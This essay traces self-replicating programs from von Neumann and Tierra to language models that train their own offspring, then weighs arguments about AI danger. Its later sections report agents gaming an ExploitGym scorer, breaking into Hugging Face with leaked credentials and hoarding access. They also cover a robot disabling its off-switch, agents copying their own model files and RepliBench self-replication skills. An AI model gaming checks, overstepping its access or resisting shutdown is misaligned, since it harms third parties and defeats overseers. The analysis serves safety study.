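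Cells use their DNA twice in the same way, and von Neumann had worked out the logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

He later moved his machine from the reservoir to a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Langton showed in 1984 that far simpler patterns, shaped like loops, can also reproduce on such a grid.

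### Worms and digital parasites

A computer worm is a program that searches for other computers it can reach and starts a copy of itself on each, and the copies do the same. In November 1988 a worm written by a student at Cornell spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. The worm didn't have to work out how to spread, because its author had decided that beforehand. Once administrators closed the openings it used, it couldn't find new ones.

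In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Tom Ray (1991), a biologist at the University of Delaware, noted with some relief that computer worms replicate but do not evolve. He wanted to create programs that did evolve. The main obstacle was that almost any random change to an ordinary program breaks it. He therefore designed Tierra, a simulated computer whose language had only 32 instructions and tolerated mutation better. The simulation was also a precaution, because outside it his programs were only data and could not run.

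Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and sets the copy running. The program serves as its own description, whereas von Neumann's machine has a separate one.

The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave each program a little processing time in turn. It altered about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring would have contained a copying error. When the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

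In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind began with a single changed bit, which made a marker in the middle of the program look like the marker at its end. The program therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce on their own. But programs could run one another's instructions, though not overwrite them, and the short programs reproduced by using the copying routine of any full-length neighbour.

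Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that got past the resistance. Some full-length programs also evolved to exploit parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processing time, and from then on it produced copies of them. Each step in Tierra was an accident that left more copies, though a person who thought of this would seem cunning.

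### Replicators that nobody wrote

Intelligence still played a part in Tierra, because Ray wrote the ancestor. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tried to do without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The simple programming language they used treats ten of a byte's 256 possible values as instructions, such as "copy a byte" or "go back and repeat". Nearly all the others do nothing.

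In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps, and split it back into two programs. Since instructions and data shared the same memory, running a pair could rewrite both programs. The researchers set no goal for the programs and did not reward any of them.

To detect replicators, they measured how well the whole soup compressed, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes, which hardly compress at all. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They had rarely been there from the start. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers put a working replicator into the soup first.

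One replicator that arose was a short loop that copied a byte, moved to the next and repeated. It wrote its copy backwards, but the copy was still identical because the code read the same in both directions.

Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation, so they concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a more direct test for replicators. They ran a program next to random bytes for several generations and checked whether its descendants still matched. This let them detect the first replicator even if it never spread, and compare the soup with simpler ways of producing programs.

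| How the programs arose | Average number tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Running in pairs in the soup | 5 million |
| Entirely new each time, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Entirely new each time, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Changing 1% of bytes at a time, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Changing 1% of bytes at a time, best mix of values | 990,000 |

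Random changes can therefore find replicators faster than the soup does, but they did so only when the researchers used their knowledge of which bytes were instructions to choose the mix of bytes. When every byte value was equally likely, changing 1% of the bytes at a time took almost 90 times as many programs as the soup. Pairing was still necessary for a takeover, since an unpaired program has no other program to overwrite.

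Both explanations leave out intelligence but rely on a suitable environment. The language already had an instruction for copying a byte, so a few instructions in the right order were enough to make a replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. No replicator arose in either version, even after billions of executions. If only one string of 25 bytes worked, a random string of that length would match it about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Many strings would probably work, but evidently too few for one to arise in these runs.

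Replicators arose on a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The first ones copied themselves indirectly. Later ones, which used the chip's instructions for copying memory, usually replaced them.

### Copying a model and breeding one

A language model is much larger than any of these programs. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and running it requires expensive chips. But it is a file, so copying it is simple in principle. Hintze cites 2024 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which language-model agents copied the files of the models they ran on.

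Such copies are exact, so there are no inherited differences for natural selection to act on. A copy on a faster computer might produce more copies than the rest, but its offspring would inherit the same numbers as all the others and would do no better on an ordinary computer.

Hintze looked for ways a language model could reproduce with inherited differences. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replicators and the experiment code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed the work. Independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

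His basic cycle follows von Neumann's scheme. The description is a string of text that Hintze calls the genome, and the cycle has four steps:

1. The software that runs the experiment prompts a small language model with "Let there be life!", and the model outputs the genome.
2. The software runs the genome as a program, which sets up a new, untrained model.
3. The program trains the new model to output the same genome after the same prompt.
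4. The software prompts the new model, and the cycle starts again.

The genome serves first as instructions for building a model and then as the text the model memorises. Because the model samples its tokens at random, it sometimes outputs a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a model with about 1.2 million learned numbers. Hintze followed it for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, an error rate of roughly one byte in 5,400. None of the other 17 could reproduce. Nearly every character in the genome was part of the program, so almost any mistake broke it. In one case, a misspelling made the program save the new model under the wrong name, so the software couldn't find it.

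If every mutation is lethal, no offspring can inherit one. Hintze therefore tested a version with 1,027 extra bytes of comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. One genome had "evs." in a comment where its parent had "ever". It worked normally, and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

He next tested whether selection could improve a bad replicator. He started with a genome for a tiny model that learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The genome contained 48 short lines, which he called genes, that set features such as the model's size and how fast it learned. A mutation in one gene changed the model slightly instead of breaking the program. Each model in a population of 100 received the same amount of computation and used some of it for training and the rest to produce offspring.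 He then drew 100 models at random from all the offspring to form the next generation.

After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations explained most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two genes at once. The first made the model slightly larger and the second made it learn faster. Every working model in the last generation had inherited both.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze favoured models that replicated quickly, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant was very fast because it hardly trained its offspring. It supplied 99 of the 100 parents in one generation, and the population died out in the next.

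Hintze also gave some genomes extra content and followed a single line of descent for each. One carried the controller for a simple game in which the player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Selection for the game produced a perfect controller in 107 steps, although the genome started with a prewritten mechanism that concentrated mutations in the controller. Another genome carried 100 questions with their answers, which did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of these had mutated, including one question that now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?", and the model answered 84 correctly.

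The models relied heavily on the software around them, which supplied the computer, the programming language and the training tools, ran every genome, and prompted every model. Hintze's comparison with viruses is a fair answer to the objection that these models don't really replicate, but virus hosts are common in nature, while his models could reproduce only in an environment built for them.

These models also replicated without being intelligent by any ordinary standard. Most had learned to recite one text and could do nothing else. Writing that text was much harder and required a capable model. Hintze asked other language models to write a working genome, given only a description of what the software would do with it. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized ones, but none of the 18 models he ran on local computers, most of them smaller, did.

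### How mutation can stop

Training a new model in every generation is slow. In another experiment, Hintze used the model's numbers as the genome. The model output a program that copied those numbers, changed a few at random, and saved the result as the model's offspring. The program also contained a controller for the block game, and models with better controllers had more offspring.

He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers initially handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and at each rate the average rose only to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate most populations died out, because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the broken versions.

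Twelve populations at that rate survived because of an unexpected kind of mutation. In each, a mutation turned most of the line that changes the model's numbers into a comment, which the computer skips. The program still copied the model but no longer mutated it.

Such a change would spread because it leaves a model with more working offspring. Suppose that a tenth of a mutating model's offspring are broken in each generation, and that a model without mutation has no broken offspring. If the two are otherwise equal, after 50 generations the model without mutation will have about 190 times as many descendants (1/0.9⁵⁰). Its descendants can never improve, but selection acts on how many offspring a model has now, so the loss of future improvements doesn't slow the spread.

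Natural selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, but cells can't copy DNA perfectly, and they need more resources the closer they get. Computers can easily make exact copies. Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may stop itself. He also tried preventing models identical to their parents from reproducing, and all 80 of those populations died out.

These results come from one design, in which the same random changes affect both the controller and the copying program. A designer could protect the copying program, as Hintze in effect did with the earlier genome by concentrating mutations in its controller. He also suggests, but did not test, a method in which a model copies its numbers exactly and then trains the copy further on a collection of texts. The model's descendants inherit this collection and vary it.

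### Teaching a larger model

A model that can hold a conversation stores far more information than fits in a short genome. To pass that information on without copying its file, it has to train its offspring. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a commercial model with about 600 million learned numbers. The model was too small to write a working genome on its own, so he first trained it to output one.

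The genome made the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new model of the same design to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. It also occasionally trained the new model on the genome itself. After about a billion tokens, the new model could reproduce the genome well enough for most copies to work.

The offspring's general knowledge lagged far behind its parent's. After two billion tokens, its scores on seven standard tests had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance. For example, if the parent scored 55% on a test where guessing gets 25%, a third of the margin would put the offspring at 35%. The offspring was more likely to keep facts for which the parent's confidence was high, and it resembled its parent least on text unlike anything the parent tended to write. Hintze expects later generations to lose more, but he measured only the first.

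More training would help, but it is unclear how much. A curve that levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin fits the results as well as a straight line that keeps rising. The parent had learned from 36 trillion tokens, about 18,000 times as many as the offspring trained on two billion. Even training on two billion tokens took two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a good home graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 offspring on ten billion tokens each would take a single home card about four and a half years.

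For now, the models small enough to reproduce by teaching can't design a replicator. The smallest model that has written a working genome had 27 billion learned numbers, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Large models are far more likely to multiply by exact copying than by teaching, and the hard part is then finding computers to run the copies on.

### Can language-model agents copy themselves unaided?

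Hintze's software provided each new model with a computer. An agent on the internet would have to obtain one, but computers cost money and their owners don't want strangers using them. Intelligence could therefore matter more for replication on the internet than in Tierra or a soup of random programs. A capable agent might find its own ways to spread, unlike a worm, which uses only the methods its author thought of.

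The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks it published in 2025. They cover obtaining a model's file, obtaining money and computing power, installing the model on a new computer, and keeping it running there. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

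The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new computer and stay there. AISI also warns that the tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would really have to do, so a model that passes them might still fail outside the test.

In a real attempt, an agent would also have to complete every stage without being noticed. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The true chance could be higher, because an agent might try again after a failure, or lower, because repeated failures would attract attention.

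AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have become much more capable since the summer of 2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

RepliBench tests whether a model can carry out the steps of replication when told to, not whether it would start on them unasked. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had "not yet" found evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Ray's ancestor, by contrast, replicated whenever it ran, because its 80 instructions did nothing else.

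## Which fears of intelligent machines require agency or self-replication?

People fear intelligent machines for several reasons. Someone might use a machine to do harm, or the machine might make a serious mistake. It might pursue a goal by means its owners would forbid, and escape their control. Or machines might multiply and evolve until they displaced us. People often hold these fears together, but a good argument against one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

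### How the fears came together

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, predicted that machines would replace people as the dominant species. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machinery. He thought usefulness did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and improve the machines they find useful.

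Butler's letter is partly a joke, but the danger it describes requires neither agency nor self-replication. He imagined machines with perfectly calm minds, without ambition, jealousy or greed. They gain power because people depend on them and spend more and more of their lives tending them. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to build new machines and repair old ones. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

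In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that machines can have a reproductive system even if they need help to reproduce. He pointed out that red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system.

A century later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed machines that learn and machines that reproduce as separate subjects. His example of learning was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which became good enough to beat Samuel. On reproduction, he argued that one machine could, in principle, shape another to work the same way.

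Wiener's main warning was that a machine might pursue a goal too literally, giving us what we asked for and not what we wanted. He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation when machinery kills their son at work. A machine that did this would be dangerous even if it were the only one of its kind.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, linked machine intelligence to self-replication in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay prompted by a conversation with Kurzweil. Joy feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because they all might copy themselves. He pointed out that one replicator can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If the number doubled every day, one replicator would become more than a million in 20 days. Joy thought we might be able to build an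 intelligent robot by about 2030, and that it would then be a small step to a species of robots that copied themselves.

### The argument for separating them

Jeff Hawkins, who compares intelligence to a map, distinguished machine intelligence from self-replication, which Joy had treated together. Jurvetson's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* reproduces a magazine's summary of a 2014 conference where both men spoke. According to the summary, Hawkins said that artificial intelligence isn't inherently dangerous, but that the ability to self-replicate is. The wording is the reporter's, and the summary doesn't give Hawkins's reasons.

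The internet worm of 1988 is a good example of what he may have meant, because it did its damage without any intelligence of its own. An excellent map, by contrast, can sit in a drawer without hurting anyone. However, the remark leaves out machines that pursue goals but don't replicate.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They thought people confuse the two because they went together in our own history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain status and have children. They added that natural selection gave even very simple animals an instinct to survive, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and didn't need such an instinct.

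LeCun and Zador supported this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Intelligence can hardly explain this difference, and LeCun and Zador suspected that testosterone had more to do with it. The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate others. They are weaker evidence that it need not want to survive, because female elephants also run from danger and search for water.

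The second person in the opening exchange relies on a similar argument. In full, it might go like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, which doesn't include wanting anything or reproducing.
2. Intelligent animals try to survive and reproduce because natural selection favoured intelligence as a means to those ends.
3. Engineers make machines intelligent by training them to predict and to solve problems, not by letting them compete to survive.
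4. So an intelligent machine need not be an agent that reproduces itself.
5. Only agents that reproduce themselves are dangerous.
6. So intelligent machines are safe.

The argument is convincing up to its first conclusion, that intelligent machines need not be self-reproducing agents. Even if Byrnes is right that hard thinking requires goals, those goals need not include reproduction.

But the second conclusion, that intelligent machines are safe, doesn't follow, because "need not" only describes what is possible. Developers may be able to build intelligent machines without goals, but many of them build agents, as Gwern expected.

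A program can also be dangerous without being a self-reproducing agent. Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Their company had a program that designed possible medicines and penalised any molecule it predicted would be toxic. For an experiment, they made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. The program had no wish to poison anyone and couldn't copy itself, but someone with a laboratory could have used the list to kill people.

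Machines can also do harm through simple mistakes. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with no intelligence, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, partly because of errors in its software.

LeCun and Zador acknowledge dangers of this kind. They expect people to use AI in weapons. They also mention failures in systems that lives depend on, and a study that predicted AI might eventually displace 47% of American jobs. They conclude only that machines are unlikely to take over by accident.

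### Power as a means to other goals

In their Scientific American essay, LeCun and Zador describe a worst case in which armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war but still obey human commands. They expect machines to stay under our command because people will set their goals and the machines will have no survival instinct to conflict with those goals. But even without such an instinct, an agent might try to survive because it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

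Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a capable agent reasons to use the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He thought that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, acquire resources, and break into other machines to copy itself. Self-replication, which Joy saw as a source of danger, is in this example one result of having a goal.

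Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing any reward. It will therefore disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death and will never reproduce.

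Russell put this example to LeCun in a public exchange after the essay came out. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. For example, the designer could subtract 0.2 from the reward for disabling the switch. The robot would then expect only 0.8 from disabling the switch, so it would leave the switch alone. But this penalty would be too small if delivering the coffee were worth 10, because the robot could then expect 9.8 if it disabled the switch and only 9 if it didn't.

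In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and colleagues prefer to make the robot unsure of what people want. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −2, perhaps because the cup is about to spill on a child. The owner can see which is true and will switch the robot off only to prevent harm. If the robot disables the switch, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so it has a reason to let its owner stop it. The reason holds only while the robot remains unsure and trusts the owner's judgement.

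*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more generally that, under certain conditions, most goals are best served by staying in operation and keeping options open. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, one of which it must choose and stay in. If we give each of the four outcomes a random value in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so entering the corridor is the right choice three times out of four. With 99 rooms, it would be right 99% of the time.

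The theorem is about agents that always make the best possible choice, whereas trained networks make mistakes. It concerns how many of all possible goals would make a particular action the best one, but developers don't choose goals at random, and most of the possible goals in the example are ones nobody would want a robot to have.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea of instrumental convergence with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, to keep the desires they have, and to choose actions that give them more choices later. But he found no general tendency for them to gain resources or improve themselves. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

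Gallow is right that a tendency can be real but small. If an agent could choose among a million plans, one plan might be three times as likely as any other and still have almost no chance of being chosen. But the goals people give agents are far from random. They tend to be difficult and take a long time, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with many of them. Developers can also train agents to stop when told to. How often real agents seek power therefore depends on their tasks and training, so we can't work it out from a theorem about random goals.

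Instrumental convergence requires a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help achieve it. It doesn't require the agent to be alive or to reproduce, so it could arise in machines even though they didn't evolve.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Some people fear that machines will start to evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the conditions for natural selection already exist. AI systems differ, new versions keep many features of earlier ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. If one company's sales agent hid its products' defects and outsold its honest rivals, other companies might copy it until most sales agents hid defects. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish and deceptive systems in this way.

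In this example people do the copying, so the fear doesn't strictly require self-replication. It requires only that some process copies systems with variations and that the copies that spread best aren't the ones that are best for us. The fear doesn't require much intelligence either, as the parasites in Tierra showed.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry defends a reply that he and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich made in *Philosophical Studies*. They compare AI development to domestication. In the wild, selfish animals tend to leave more offspring, but a farmer decides which animals breed and may exclude those that bite. Developers likewise keep the systems that people find useful, so Boudry expects machines to be docile rather than selfish.

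Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people when it is applied to machines. An animal's goals are lasting drives that belong to a single self and include a deep impulse to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the situation, and the program does nothing until someone asks it for something. Boudry also says that language models only appear to deceive their users. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes deceives birds, and its genes spread because the trick works, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives its users.

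This is less true of a model in training, because people's ratings can reward a persuasive wrong answer. The model as a whole isn't competing to survive, but such answers become more common because they are rewarded. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. People can lose their savings to a model's false advice whether or not the model had anything to gain.

Domestication also has side effects. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces left them with trouble breathing. Owners can only select for behaviour they notice, so a dog that steals food only when nobody is watching will seem well trained. Boudry concedes that AI developers may increasingly resemble traditional breeders, who chose animals by how they looked and behaved without understanding what produced those traits.

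Three researchers who had warned about "Evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS* used this difficulty against Boudry, but the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Boudry accepts that machines could develop drives of their own if they replicated in the wild for millions of generations, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. But many hosts may die before a virus becomes milder. In 1950 Australia released a virus that killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon spread, but a great many rabbits had already died.

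The disagreement is mostly about who selects the AI systems. Boudry is right that people still decide which ones to keep. Hendrycks would reply that people under competitive pressure may have little choice, just as a farmer may have to keep the breed that sells best. Butler's letter contains both ideas, since he thought people were selecting machines for their usefulness and would end up as the machines' domestic animals.

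### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

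OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of them found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software, and it asked for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, which took them no more than four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

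The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They used passwords and similar credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, then found flaws in the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

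METR thought most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it came up in the reasoning of 97 agents, finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and gaining shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

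Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called what the other agents were doing "clearly unethical".

The agents were intelligent by the working definition, since they found flaws that nobody had known about. They also had agency, because they pursued a passing score for days and changed their plans when one failed. OpenAI had supplied the goal, but not quite in the form they pursued. It wanted to know whether the agents could break into certain programs, and they tried to get the scorer to record that they had. The agents chose most of the steps themselves or took them from one another.

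Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether. OpenAI says they began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. We would expect this from Omohundro's argument, because such resources are useful for many goals.

The agents showed much less sign of wanting to survive, which seems to have mattered to them only when it helped them to pass. Several deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could find out how the scorer worked. METR reports that one agent told another to go ahead with a test only if it accepted "permadeath", and the second agent was ready to do so, though the test would almost certainly ruin its own chances. Many of these volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to gain by continuing. An agent that still hoped to pass removed its own risky experiment minutes before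 it submitted its answer.

LeCun and Zador were therefore right that intelligence doesn't have to come with a survival instinct, but the agents broke into another company's computers without one.

The case is harder for Boudry. These agents were thoroughly domesticated in his sense, because OpenAI had controlled every stage of their development. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that one of the training runs that contributed to the model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and the marking code, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Like the bulldog's breeders, OpenAI got an unwanted trait along with the ones it had selected.

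Intelligence alone didn't cause the break-in. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The impossible tasks also mattered. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them.

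The agents didn't need to reproduce either, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them at once by running its models many times. Joy feared replicators because one can become many, but anyone with enough computers can start many copies of a model.

Self-replication would have made the agents harder to stop. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity that led it to the cause only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. But OpenAI could then end the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. If the agents had been running copies of that model on other people's computers, OpenAI would have had to find every copy. A replicator can also keep spreading after its maker loses interest or goes bankrupt. This is a good reason to measure models' replication skills, even though a model can do a great deal of damage without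 them.

### What each fear requires

The table gives the minimum that each fear requires. None of the fears depends on whether machines are alive. An evolving population of programs might count as living under the Darwinian definition, but calling it alive wouldn't make it more or less dangerous.

| Fear | Intelligence | Agency in the machine | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as designing a nerve agent | Enough to help with the harmful task | No, because a person supplies the goal | No |
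| Error, such as a radiation overdose | No, though people may trust an intelligent machine with more important decisions | No | No |
| Loss of control, such as the break-in at Hugging Face | Enough to get round people's controls | Yes, except in Butler's version, in which people gradually become dependent on machines | No, but it would make the machines harder to stop |
| Evolving populations, such as selfish programs that spread across the internet | No, as Ray's parasites and biological viruses show | No, though selection might eventually produce it | Yes, unless people or companies do the copying |
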